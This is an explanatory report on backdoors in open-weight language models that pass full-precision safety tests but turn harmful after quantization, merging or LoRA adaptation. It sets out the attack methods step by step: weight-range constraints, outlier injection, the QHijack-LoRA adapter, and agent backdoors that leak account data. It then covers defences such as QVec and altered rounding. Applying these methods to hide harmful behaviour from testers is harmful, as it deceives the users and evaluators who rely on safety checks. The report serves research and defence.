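# Backdoors in quantized, merged and fine-tuned versions of open-weight AI models

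## How open-weight models are changed and passed on

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the numbers produced by training, are available to the public. The best known are language models, which write text or code in reply to a request. People who download such a model seldom leave it unchanged. They train it further on their own data, combine it with other models or compress it to fit on a laptop, and many publish the result. Each of these modifications alters what the model computes, so a test of the original does not show how the new version behaves.

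Attackers can exploit that gap by planting a backdoor in a model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Since 2024 researchers have built language models that behave well in tests but become harmful after someone compresses, merges or fine-tunes them.

People share models mainly through model hubs, sites where they can publish and download them. The largest, Hugging Face, had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models by 2025, and Hugging Face (2026) noted that users increasingly make their own fine-tuned models and adapters. By August 2026 the number of public models had reached 2.96 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the company's mid-year report. Of these, 151,448 were built on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to a passage from the report quoted by Constellation Research, and people were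 adding roughly 180 to 210 more Qwen-based models each day.

### The developer's release

A popular open-weight model can have hundreds of modified versions. Meta released Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, in September 2024. It published the model in full precision, the 16- or 32-bit form in which developers usually publish and test their models. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) counted 845 fine-tuned versions, 617 adapters, 25 merges and 230 quantized versions of it on Hugging Face on 7 January 2026.

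At this first step, the developer knows how the training went and usually tests the model, running benchmarks and reporting the results in a model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model on a hub. Even here, safety documentation is often incomplete. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a card, and 376 of the cards had fields on safety. Many of those fields held only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, and did not specify which tests the developer had run or where the model had failed them. The number of downloads had almost no relation to how much a card contained about safety and governance.

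### Fine-tuning by a stranger

The next person in the chain downloads the model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new data, such as worked programming problems or customer-service conversations. Full fine-tuning may change every weight slightly. It takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less.

LoRA leaves the base model's weights frozen and learns a small update to add to them. If a frozen weight is 0.36 and its update is −0.03, the adapted model uses 0.33. A layer's weights form a large table, or matrix, W. LoRA stores the update to W as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that for an input x the layer computes Wx + BAx. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the update to that matrix needs only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The file that holds these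 numbers is called a LoRA adapter. People can share it separately from the base model and attach or remove it as they like, or permanently add the update to the base weights.

Few people who publish fine-tuned models write anything about safety. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small base models, kept the 1,298 whose cards mentioned fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model judge each card. It classified 1,067 cards as explaining the task, 362 as naming the training data and 147 as documenting any intention or measure related to safety. The last figure overstates the number of precautions, since the maker of one model that Han and Takahashi went on to study had deliberately removed its refusals, and they recorded this as a safety note.

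They also compared eight other versions of Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's own instruction-trained version. The eight scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety tests, which check whether a model goes along with harmful requests. One of the eight was Meta's model before instruction training, which accounts for part of the drop. The descriptions of the others did not reliably indicate how safe they were. A version that its maker had trained on a content-safety dataset lost 14.2 points, while Vikhr-Instruct, whose model card has no safety note, gained 6.2. Small differences in these scores deserve little weight, because the three language models that judged the replies all gave the same label to only about 22% of replies in a reliability check. A 14-point drop is harder to attribute to the judges. Ordinary training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, even without an attacker.

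### Merging with another model

A third person may now combine the fine-tuned model with a different one. Model merging takes several fine-tuned versions of the same base and computes a single set of weights from them, with no further training. The usual account of it rests on the task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base. In the simplest method, task arithmetic, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, set out along with its main variants, the merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of the task vectors:

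merged = base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Here each τ is a task vector, and each λ is a factor chosen by the person merging the models. For example, if a weight is 1.0 in the base model and fine-tuning changes it by +0.4 in one model and −0.2 in another, setting both factors to 0.5 gives a merged weight of 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 1.1. This differs from the weight in both parents, which is 1.4 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The same is true of most other weights, so good test results for both parents are no substitute for testing the merged model. Other methods modify the task vectors before adding them. DARE sets a random share of their entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, while TIES-Merging drops the smallest entries and resolves cases where task vectors change the same weight in opposite directions.

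Merging takes little skill or equipment. *Model Merging* (2026) describes people producing strong models on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, by choosing little more than the scaling factors used to add models together. According to the paper, merges make up roughly 30% of the entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard. The people who make these merges therefore test them, but the leaderboard scores knowledge and reasoning, so a merge can rank highly without anyone having checked which requests it refuses.

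Merges also complicate a model's ancestry. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found chains of derivatives many generations long. Without merges, each model has at most one parent, so a user can follow a single line back to the developer. A merge has two or more parents, each with its own history of training by people the user may never have heard of.

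### Quantization by a third party

A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for many laptops. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4. At 4 bits, only sixteen values are available, so the conversion program rounds each weight to the nearest one.

If the points on the grid are 0.25 apart, every weight between 0.125 and 0.375 rounds to the nearest point, 0.25. Weights of 0.14 and 0.36 therefore both become 0.25. Two models can differ in every weight at full precision and still become the same quantized model. Weights that are close together can also round to different points. For example, 0.12 and 0.14 are on either side of the boundary at 0.125, so the first becomes 0 and the second becomes 0.25.

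In the notation that Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, use for rounding to evenly spaced points, a weight w becomes

Q(w) = s × clip(round(w / s))

where s is the step. For 0.36 and a step of 0.25, w / s is 1.44, which rounds to 1 and gives back 0.25. The clipping keeps the rounded number within the range that the bits can express, from −8 to 7 at 4 bits, so this grid runs from −2.00 to 1.75. Real methods do not use one step for a whole model. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, describe a common family of methods that divides the weights into blocks, scales each block by its largest weight and then rounds. One unusually large weight makes the grid coarser for all its neighbours.

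Rounding can also erase small updates. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), which trains adapters for already quantized models, notes that a weight on a grid point does not change until its accumulated update reaches half a step. On the grid above, an update of +0.10 to a weight of 0.25 disappears when the result is rounded again, while an update of +0.13 moves the weight to 0.50. An attacker can also change a full-precision model without changing its quantized form by keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value.

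Either a publisher or the user may quantize a model. Some methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose the rounded values. They take time and computing power, so one party usually runs them once and publishes the result. Egashira and colleagues point out that the simpler rounding methods are fast enough for users to run on their own computers after downloading the full-precision model. In that case, only the user has the quantized version to test.

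Published conversions reach a large audience. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports that by April 2026, a family of merged models had about 33,000 downloads from its makers' own pages and about 63,600 from other accounts. Most of the downloads from other accounts were in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp, Ollama and similar programs use to run models locally. The split among publishers is even more extreme for Qwen models, where Alibaba's team made only 54 of 28,531 GGUF conversions, according to The AI Wire.

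The people who publish conversions leave little evidence of testing them. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran 305 files from Ollama's official library and found no record, on the library's pages or in the files, that anyone had checked whether they worked. Seven broken files produced text at normal speed but solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-bit versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and each rebuild matched the published file exactly. This shows that the conversion had ruined these five models while running as intended, without corruption or tampering. For one of the affected models, a conversion that used sample text raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three levels of compression.

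A change in what a model refuses is much harder for users to notice than a loss of its ability to write working code. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about seven billion weights. In nine of them, the quality of the text held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A publisher who tested safety only where quality looked doubtful would have approved all nine.

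Other tests found smaller changes in both directions. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small models prompts written to get around their refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them in full precision and 34.8% after 4-bit quantization. The quantized model also refused more harmless requests phrased in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer, and Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases after quantization, up from 18.0% in full precision.

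Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors, or replacing them with random noise of equal size, moved the models by several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. The shifts therefore depended on the particular errors from each conversion. This may explain why the two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that it refused 22.7 points less often after AWQ quantization, while Kaya found no significant change with AWQ. The studies also used different prompts and different files. Kaya concludes that somebody has to compare each quantized file with its own original.

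### What reaches the laptop

The developer tested the model before others fine-tuned, merged and quantized it into the 4-bit file that the user downloads. The person who fine-tuned it probably checked how it did on the new task, the person who merged it probably checked its ranking, and the person who quantized it perhaps checked only that the conversion finished. The user sees whether it answers sensibly. Kaya observes that people usually check only the capability of a 4-bit copy, and that users trust its refusals without testing them.

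According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), a reader can work out how a script or configuration file behaves from its contents, but the behaviour of a fine-tuned, merged or quantized model lies in learned numbers that nobody can interpret by inspection alone.

### Backdoors, triggers and malicious files

In an ordinary backdoor, the condition that sets off the planted behaviour is a trigger in the input, such as a rare word in a request or a small patch in an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears. If a model gives the attacker's answer to 90 of 100 requests that contain the trigger, the rate is 90%.

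An attack success rate needs a baseline, because a model without a backdoor also makes mistakes, and some of them will match what the attacker wants. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that an untampered content-moderation adapter, run in full precision, labelled 7.33% of the unsafe requests in their target category as safe, so an attack success rate of 7% there would not have been a sign of an attack. They also counted how often the planted answer appeared on inputs outside the target group, since a backdoor that activates at random is soon noticed.

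Three dangers that arise along the chain are easy to confuse, and they call for different checks.

A backdoor planted in a model can still work after a second person merges or fine-tunes that model. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite two such attacks on merging, BadMerging for image models and Merge Hijacking for language models. Because the harmful behaviour exists before the change, a tester who happened to use the backdoor's trigger on the published model would see it.

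A change can also activate an inactive backdoor. A model with a quantization-conditioned backdoor behaves well in full precision but shows the planted behaviour once someone quantizes it. Researchers have also built backdoors that are activated by merging or fine-tuning. Such backdoors may need no trigger in the user's request. Before the change, there may be no request that brings out the harm, so more testing of the published model does not help, and testers have to run the version that people will use.

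Malicious code in a model file is separate from the weights, which may themselves be harmless. Some file formats can store code as well as numbers, and the user's computer runs that code when it opens the file. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in February 2024 researchers reported roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face that ran code of the attacker's choosing on any machine that loaded them. File scanners can find malicious code without running the model, but a clean scan is not evidence that the weights are free of backdoors. Copying the weights into a format that cannot hold code protects the next user's computer from this attack but does not remove any backdoor in the weights.

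## Backdoors that quantization activates

The first models with quantization-conditioned backdoors were image classifiers. According to Egashira and colleagues, the earliest designs involved training a harmless full-precision model and its harmful quantized version together, but this training was unstable, and the quantized version often turned out harmless. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Hua Ma and colleagues instead planted the backdoor first and then hid it.

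Ma and colleagues' classifiers behaved normally until someone quantized them with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones, or with the similar PyTorch Mobile. Four backdoor detectors of the time (Neural Cleanse, STRIP, ABS and MNTD) missed the backdoor in the full-precision models, although it worked in the quantized versions. Ma and colleagues traced the attack to the general practice of rounding a model after training, which other programs also use, so adjusting TensorFlow Lite would not have prevented it.

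In 2024 Egashira and colleagues built the first quantization-conditioned backdoors in language models. A backdoor in a language model can affect the code it writes, the advice it gives and the commands it sends to other software, whereas a backdoor in a classifier can only make it choose a wrong category.

### How a harmless model rounds to a harmful one

The attack has three stages. The attacker first fine-tunes an ordinary model until it behaves harmfully both in full precision and after quantization, for instance by writing insecure code.

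The attacker then works out how far each weight can move without changing the quantized model. On a grid with points 0.25 apart, for example, a weight of 0.30 can move anywhere between 0.125 and 0.375. The largest weight in each block has to stay fixed because it sets the grid.

In the last stage, the attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well again and pulls back any weight that leaves its range. The resulting model writes secure code, but its weights still round to the same values as the harmful model's. Anyone who quantizes it with the method the attacker expected gets the harmful model.

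Rounding can reverse a filter's decision. Suppose a toy filter has a single weight, w, and blocks a message when w × x is greater than 0.3, where x measures how dangerous the message looks. With w = 0.36, the filter blocks a message with x = 1. Quantization on the same grid rounds w to 0.25, and the message gets through. A tester who ran only the full-precision filter would see it work correctly. In a language model, the attacker can spread the change over billions of weights, each of which moves only slightly.

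Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two full-precision models can behave differently even if their quantized weights are identical. Their proof takes one input and one weight that affects the model's output on it. The weight can vary within a range without changing its rounded value. The output varies continuously with the weight, so two values in this range give different outputs, while the quantized model stays the same. If the full-precision model is close to the boundary between two answers, this small change in the weight can be enough to change its answer.

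The proof shows only that some difference exists. It does not show how large the difference can be or guarantee that the ranges around a harmful model contain a harmless-looking one. Egashira and colleagues also lacked this guarantee and relied on experiments.

### The first tests on language models

One of their models was StarCoder-3b, which has about three billion weights and writes code. They had it complete programs in which four kinds of security flaw could occur, and checked the results with an automatic analyser. The original model produced secure code in 70.5% of cases. The attacked model did so in 82.6% of cases in full precision, but in only 2.8% after 8-bit quantization with LLM.int8(). After 4-bit quantization, its code was secure in 5.6% of cases with NF4 and 7.2% with FP4.

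Other measures would not have revealed the attack. The original model solved 20.2% of the HumanEval programming problems, while the attacked model solved 23.6% in full precision and 19.8% after 8-bit quantization. Before quantization, the attacked model looked both safer and slightly more capable, so a user comparing the two would have had reason to choose it.

The attack also worked for behaviour unrelated to code. After quantization, an attacked version of Google's Gemma-2b refused up to 39.1% of ordinary instructions, compared with 0.73% in full precision. Another version mentioned McDonald's in up to 74.7% of its answers, compared with 0.13% in full precision. Microsoft's safety training before release did not protect Phi-3-mini, which mentioned McDonald's in 0.27% of its answers before quantization and 72.3% after. None of these backdoors needed a trigger in the user's request.

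Quantization can weaken a model's safety without any attacker, so Egashira and colleagues checked whether their attack was responsible for the less secure code. They repeated its final stage on the smaller StarCoder-1b without keeping the weights in their ranges. The model's code was then about as secure after quantization as before. When they kept the weights in those ranges, the gap was at least 53.2 percentage points under every quantization method they tested.

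Some models are easier to attack than others. On secure code, the largest gap was 80.1 points for Microsoft's Phi-2 and 56.3 for StarCoder-1b. Phi-2 has more large weights, which make the quantization grid coarser and the ranges almost twice as wide. This gives an attacker more room to hide the harmful behaviour.

A different research group, Seo, Park and Park (2026), has since reproduced the attack in *ReQOR* on four chat models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights. In full precision, the attacked models complied with none of the harmful requests in the test. After quantization, they complied with 82% to 89%, averaged over the same three methods. The attack was less reliable at making models insert a brand name, with averages between 16% and 38%. *ReQOR* also tested a later variant called ACL, which was not always hidden before quantization. One Gemma model attacked with ACL already complied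 with 66.67% of harmful requests in full precision, so an ordinary safety test would have caught it.

### Why GGUF's k-quants seemed safer

The 2024 attack worked on simple rounding methods, which round each block of weights to a grid set only by the block's largest weight. GGUF files usually use more complex methods called k-quants. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 k-quant models. The number after the "Q" in a k-quant's name is the approximate number of bits per weight, so Q4_K_M is a 4-bit version and Q6_K is a 6-bit one.

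A k-quant converter processes 256 weights at a time, in groups of 16 or 32. For each group it tries several step sizes, and at some bit widths also an offset, and looks for the combination with the smallest total rounding error. Every weight in the group can affect this choice. For example, if changing one weight shrinks the group's best step from 0.25 to 0.24, a neighbouring weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.48 instead of 0.25, even though it has not changed.

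Holding the largest weight constant no longer keeps the quantization grid constant, so an attacker trying to make the full-precision model look harmless could accidentally alter the quantized model. Calculating exactly how far each weight can move without changing the quantized model is infeasible, because the weights' ranges depend on one another. For a time, this complexity seemed to protect against the attack.

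Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that approximate ranges were enough to preserve the harmful behaviour. They estimated each weight's range from its rounding error, the distance between the original weight and its quantized value. Moving a weight within this range usually leaves its quantized value unchanged. In one check, about 80% of the weights kept their quantized values when the scales stayed fixed, and the harmful behaviour survived the changes in the rest.

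They tested three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with nine types of k-quant. The largest differences between full precision and quantization were 88.7 percentage points for secure code, 85.0 for inserting a brand name and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. All three figures come from Llama-3.1-8B, in a version of the attack that aimed one published model at all nine types simultaneously. Each is the best of nine results, and the effect was considerably weaker with some of the other types:

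| Share of responses (%) | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, nine k-quant types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 71.5 | 100.0 | 11.3 to 44.4 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7 | 1.6 | 21.1 to 31.7 |
| Mentions of the brand | 0.1 | 0.9 | 23.9 to 85.9 |

Choosing a higher-quality file did not help much. With the 6-bit Q6_K, the attacked model still wrote secure code in only 30.8% of cases.

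*Mind the Gap* also reports attacks that weaken chat models' refusals once the models are quantized. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 10.3% of a set of harmful requests. In full precision, the attacked version complied with none, so it would have scored better than the original on a safety test. As a Q4_K_M file, it complied with 75.0%.

Because volunteers publish many of the GGUF conversions, an honest one can activate the backdoor and upload the harmful version under a trusted name.

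### Guessing how others will quantize the model

The person who uploads a full-precision model cannot control how others will quantize it, so an attacker must either guess the quantization method correctly or design an attack that works with several. Dardini and colleagues tested what happens when the guess is wrong. They attacked two translation models, Meta's NLLB-200 and M2M100, each with just over a billion weights, to make the models confuse friendly and hostile forces when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian.

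When the attack was prepared for the quantization method in use, neither NLLB-200 nor M2M100 swapped any of the terms in full precision. After 8-bit quantization, NLLB-200 swapped 55.96% of them and M2M100 swapped 83.32%. After 4-bit NF4 quantization, the figures were 82.27% for NLLB-200 and 85.02% for M2M100.

In a separate experiment, the attack was prepared for 8-bit quantization only and then tested with other quantization methods. NLLB-200 swapped 83.99% of the terms at 8 bits, 46.33% with NF4 and 5.12% with FP4. NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits, so whether the backdoor works depends on where the points on each grid lie relative to the weights, not on the number of bits. M2M100's swap rate fell from 86.44% at 8 bits to 5.46% with NF4, but this may be partly because the NF4 model translated badly. It scored only 8.64 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference,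 so the low swap rate is limited evidence that NF4 protects against the backdoor.

Dardini and colleagues also gave two small chat models a right-wing slant that appeared after quantization. None of the slant seen at 8 bits remained in either model with NF4, a 4-bit method, once they corrected for their measure of slant being neutral at 1 rather than 0. Without that correction, 68% to 84% of the effect seemed to carry over from 8-bit to 4-bit methods. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 1.288 at 8 bits and 0.877 with NF4, which is 68% as high but on the other side of neutral.

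These figures all come from single runs on models of around a billion weights, and the military messages were synthetic. Dardini and colleagues also report that translation quality fell by 5 to 6 BLEU points in full precision, a drop that a strict buyer might notice.

Results from *Mind the Gap* suggest that carry-over also depends on the planted behaviour. When its GGUF attack targeted two other 4-bit methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of secure code fell from 88.4% to 13.0% with HQQ and from 96.0% to 42.6% with GPTQ. But the brand name appeared in only 1.3% of answers with HQQ and 1.1% with GPTQ, compared with 40.2% with GGUF.

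GPTQ is harder to attack in this way because it rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. The rounded value of one weight then depends on the others, so keeping each weight within its own range no longer ensures that the quantized model stays harmful.

In *Widening the Gap*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) got around this obstacle with a different attack, which adds unusually large weights, or outliers, to the model. Quantization rounds all the weights in a block to the same grid. If the grid has seven steps above zero and the largest weight in the block is 1.75, the steps are 0.25 apart. If the largest weight is 14, the steps are 2 apart, and every weight between −1 and 1 becomes zero. The attack uses this loss of small weights to make quantization change the model's behaviour in a way the attacker has chosen.

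Zhan and colleagues report that outlier injection works consistently with AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's I-quants, which use sample text to reduce errors in the model's internal activity. Seo and colleagues tested the attack on three combinations of model and behaviour, including one with the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It succeeded in eight of nine configurations. In those eight, the harmful behaviour never appeared before quantization but appeared in 68.17% of cases on average afterwards. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only 1.1 points. These more elaborate methods withstood earlier attacks because of how those attacks worked, so their users cannot count on the same protection against outlier injection.

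### Agents that act on the output

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web search or a payment system. The model writes a tool call, a structured command that names a tool and its inputs, and a program carries it out. The program rejects calls in the wrong format, so a backdoor that damages the model's ability to write valid calls is of little use to an attacker.

In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) first applied the 2024 method to Qwen3.5-4B without modification. The backdoor worked after quantization, but the model had become a poor agent. On harmless requests that needed one tool call, it made too many calls 70% of the time and averaged about five. Liu and Yan then changed only part of the network, leaving alone the layers that matter most for formatting. The attacked model still made too many calls in 22% of cases, so a careful operator might have noticed a problem.

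They tested this version on six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. Depending on the task, the planted behaviour was to call the attacker's chosen tool, insert a marker into an otherwise correct call, or recommend a particular travel company. It required both quantization and a trigger in the text. None of the attacked models showed it in full precision. After quantization, the attack success rate was 76% to 100%, counting only whichever of three quantization methods worked best for the attacker on each model and task. The rate might have been lower with the other two methods.

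The attack's success again depended on the quantizer, at 87% of cases with AWQ and none with GPTQ. AWQ rounds each weight separately once it has chosen the scales, so most of the attacker's preparation survived. Liu and Yan found that the harmful model from the first stage still misbehaved after GPTQ quantization. The final stage, which made the model look harmless in full precision, had moved the weights enough for GPTQ to round them differently.

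In a demonstration, Liu and Yan loaded the same files for a nine-billion-weight model on two servers, one running it in full precision and the other with NF4 quantization. When a user asked for the return on an investment, the full-precision model called the calculator and stopped. The quantized model called the calculator and then made nine calls to a reporting tool chosen by the attacker. It did so in all ten runs, even without the trigger.

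The nine calls made without the trigger in the server demonstration contradicted the main tests, in which no model called the attacker's tool without it. In those tests, the tools available for harmless requests did not include the attacker's target. Real agents usually have the same tools available for every request, as in the server demonstration. The backdoor was therefore more active in realistic use than in the benchmark, but also easier to spot, because nine unexplained calls would stand out in a log.

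In a further test, an agent carried out a task in a simulated bank and read a payment memo whose text the attacker controlled. The quantized agent copied account information into an outgoing payment in all 20 attempts for each item of information. The agent never did this at full precision or when the memo was harmless. This kind of damage can occur without anyone reading or approving the model's output.

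### A harmful adapter on a trusted base model

All the attacks described so far alter the base model, so a user could try to avoid them by downloading it directly from a developer such as Meta. Li, Zhu and colleagues show that this user can still be attacked through a LoRA adapter from someone else. Their attack, QHijack-LoRA, leaves the base model untouched and does not require the attacker to know how the user will quantize it.

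A tester who checks the adapter in full precision runs Wx + BAx, the base model's layer plus the adapter's update. In use, the base has been through quantization but the adapter has not. The calculation becomes

Q(W)x + BAx = Wx + BAx + (Q(W) − W)x

The last term is the base model's rounding error. The attacker cannot change this error but can calculate it by quantizing the base model, which is public. QHijack-LoRA uses an adapter that makes the model respond correctly when the error is absent and give the attacker's answer to certain inputs when it is present. The user therefore activates the backdoor by quantizing a clean base model.

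Li, Zhu and colleagues started from three published adapters. One moderates content with Llama-3.1-8B, another judges the tone of financial news with Mistral-7B, and the third chooses tools with Qwen3-4B. In each case they picked a type of input and a wrong answer. The moderation adapter was to label requests on a forbidden subject, such as controlled substances, as safe. The financial adapter was to call negative news neutral, and the tool adapter was to replace one chosen tool with another. No special phrase had to appear in the input. The table shows how often each adapter gave the attacker's answer on the chosen inputs:

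| Attack success rate (%) | Full precision | NF4 | FP4 | Nearest rounding | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 7.33 | 70.67 | 91.67 | 72.67 | 94.00 | 47.67 |
| Financial tone | 1.33 | 99.67 | 100.00 | 94.33 | 98.67 | 100.00 |
| Tool choice | 0.00 | 96.80 | 88.00 | 97.60 | 92.80 | 96.80 |

The 7.33% for moderation in full precision is the original adapter's error rate. Quantization alone barely affected the original, which labelled between 6.67% and 10.00% of the same requests as safe under the five methods. The rise to between 47.67% and 94.00% therefore comes from the attack.

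On inputs outside the forbidden subject, the attacked moderation adapter did slightly better than the original. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 91.24 in full precision, compared with 88.19 for the original. The two adapters' weight updates were also almost the same size. The attacked tool adapter was easier to detect with nearest rounding. It wrongly chose the attacker's tool for 14% of other requests, and its F1 score fell to 84.90, compared with 98.81 for the original tool adapter.

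For comparison, Li, Zhu and colleagues trained a moderation adapter with an ordinary backdoor. It gave the attacker's answer for 94% of the chosen inputs even in full precision, so a test that included such inputs would have caught it. They also modified the older three-stage method to work on adapters. Its success rate was at most 33.67% when only the base was quantized, because the method relies on rounding the weights that the attacker controls, which stay in full precision in this setup. When they quantized the moderation adapter as well, the method's average success rate rose to 94%.

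QHijack-LoRA was less reliable with quantization settings and tools that were not used in training. For content moderation, changing the round-to-nearest settings lowered the success rate from 72.67% to between 31.67% and 46.33%. With GPTQ, the rate ranged from 24.67% to 53.33% depending on the sample texts. With AWQ, it stayed at about 94% because the rounding errors changed little between settings.

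They then tried other 4-bit tools (GGUF, HQQ and AutoRound) in six combinations with the three adapters. Success rates ranged from 40.33% to 77.80%, compared with at most 7.67% for the original adapters. They did not test the moderation adapter with GGUF, a setup many people would use at home. At 8 bits, the attack largely stopped working. The attacked adapters gave the chosen answer in 12.05% to 15.67% of cases, compared with 0% to 6.67% for the original adapters. An 8-bit grid is much finer, so the rounding error that the adapter responds to is smaller.

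The attack's success rate also depends on whether the user merges the adapter into the base model before quantizing, which changes Q(W) + BA to Q(W + BA). With AWQ, merging first reduced the success rate to 19.00% for moderation and 1.60% for tool choice, but with nearest rounding the tool-choice adapter still reached 98.40%. Merging before quantizing is therefore an unreliable precaution. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose comparing the adapter's decisions on the full-precision base with its decisions on the exact quantized base that the user will run.

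### From the laboratory to a download

The largest model in these experiments has nine billion weights, far fewer than many open-weight models. Egashira and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models with 70 billion weights, and their results for smaller models show no clear trend that would predict how larger models would behave. The largest gap in secure code was 56.3 points for StarCoder-1b, 79.8 for StarCoder-3b and 64.4 for StarCoder-7b.

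The researchers built all of these backdoors themselves, and Liu and Yan state that they do not claim any particular public model contains one. The experiments also assume that someone has already chosen the attacker's model or adapter, so they do not measure how many people would choose it. An attacker on a real hub would have to compete with well-known developers for downloads, although better full-precision scores could help.

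The harm also depends on how people run the model. Someone who uses it in full precision never activates the backdoor. If a user picks a quantization method that the attacker did not anticipate, the backdoor may have a weaker effect or none, but the user cannot know this without testing the quantized model.

An attacker could also plant a backdoor while quantizing a harmless model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMQuA* by altering the quantized weights directly. Their backdoor made models refuse more than 90% of the requests it targeted, with very little loss of general ability. Because the full-precision original has no backdoor, quantizing it again with a program that hasn't been tampered with gives a clean file.

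The rebuilding test that Patodiya used on Ollama's files does not detect quantization-conditioned backdoors. If a file rebuilt from the same source with the same settings does not match the published one, someone may have tampered with the conversion. With a quantization-conditioned backdoor, the files match because honest conversion of the attacker's model produces exactly the harmful file that the user downloaded.

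## Suppressing a backdoor that quantization activates

Someone who quantizes a suspect model still has the full-precision version, which the attacker has made sure behaves well. A defender who uses this version as a reference and pulls the quantized copy back towards it may suppress the backdoor without learning what it does. Seo and colleagues assume that the defender has both versions and some harmless sample text, but no clean copy of the model from before the attack and no examples of the planted behaviour. The defender may not know whether there was an attack.

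Older methods for removing backdoors are poorly suited to ones that quantization activates. They have no active backdoor to find in the full-precision model. Once the model is quantized, retraining is difficult because it relies on tiny adjustments, but rounded weights can move only in whole steps. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, found that some existing removal methods could weaken these backdoors when applied blindly to full-precision image classifiers, but the results were unstable.

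The newer defences differ in what they change. The toy filter from the previous section illustrates how they work. Quantization rounds its weight of 0.36 to 0.25, below the 0.3 needed to block a dangerous message. A defence succeeds if the quantized filter blocks that message again.

### Moving the weights before rounding

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every weight before quantizing the model. If the noise raises the filter's weight from 0.36 to 0.38, it rounds to 0.50 and the filter works. If the noise lowers the weight to 0.34, it still rounds as the attacker planned. The defender cannot choose which way the noise moves each weight, but the attack depends on many weights rounding as planned, so changing how some of them round may be enough to suppress the backdoor.

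QVec moves each weight in a chosen direction instead. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, treat the change caused by rounding as a task vector, as if quantization had fine-tuned the model to misbehave. They quantize the model once, measure the change in each weight, and subtract a fraction α of it from the full-precision weights:

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

They then quantize W′. In the filter, rounding takes the weight from 0.36 to 0.25, a change of −0.11. With α = 0.3, the corrected weight is 0.393, which rounds to 0.50. With α = 0.1, it is 0.371, which still rounds to 0.25. A larger α makes more weights round to a different grid point, including weights that the model needs for ordinary tasks.

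An attacked Gemma-2B model mentioned a brand in 92.9% of answers after 8-bit quantization. QVec cut the rate to 0.07%, the same as before quantization, while noise cut it to 2.73%. On StarCoder-1b at 8 bits, QVec raised the share of secure code from 2.7% to 77%, compared with 48.4% for noise. Noise was better at stopping needless refusals with FP4, leaving 3.73% compared with QVec's 10.3%. Both methods could lower MMLU scores. In the brand-name test with NF4, the score fell from 38.9 to 31.9 with QVec and to 30.7 with noise.

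### Changing how weights round

A defender can also leave the full-precision weights unchanged and round some of them to the second-nearest grid point instead of the nearest. Li, Cai and colleagues reasoned that weights with large rounding errors give an attacker the most room to hide a backdoor. Changing how those weights are rounded also adds the least error. The filter's weight of 0.36 is 0.11 from 0.25 and 0.14 from 0.50, so rounding it up adds little error and restores the filter. A weight of 0.26 is almost on a grid point already, so rounding it up to 0.50 would seriously distort it.

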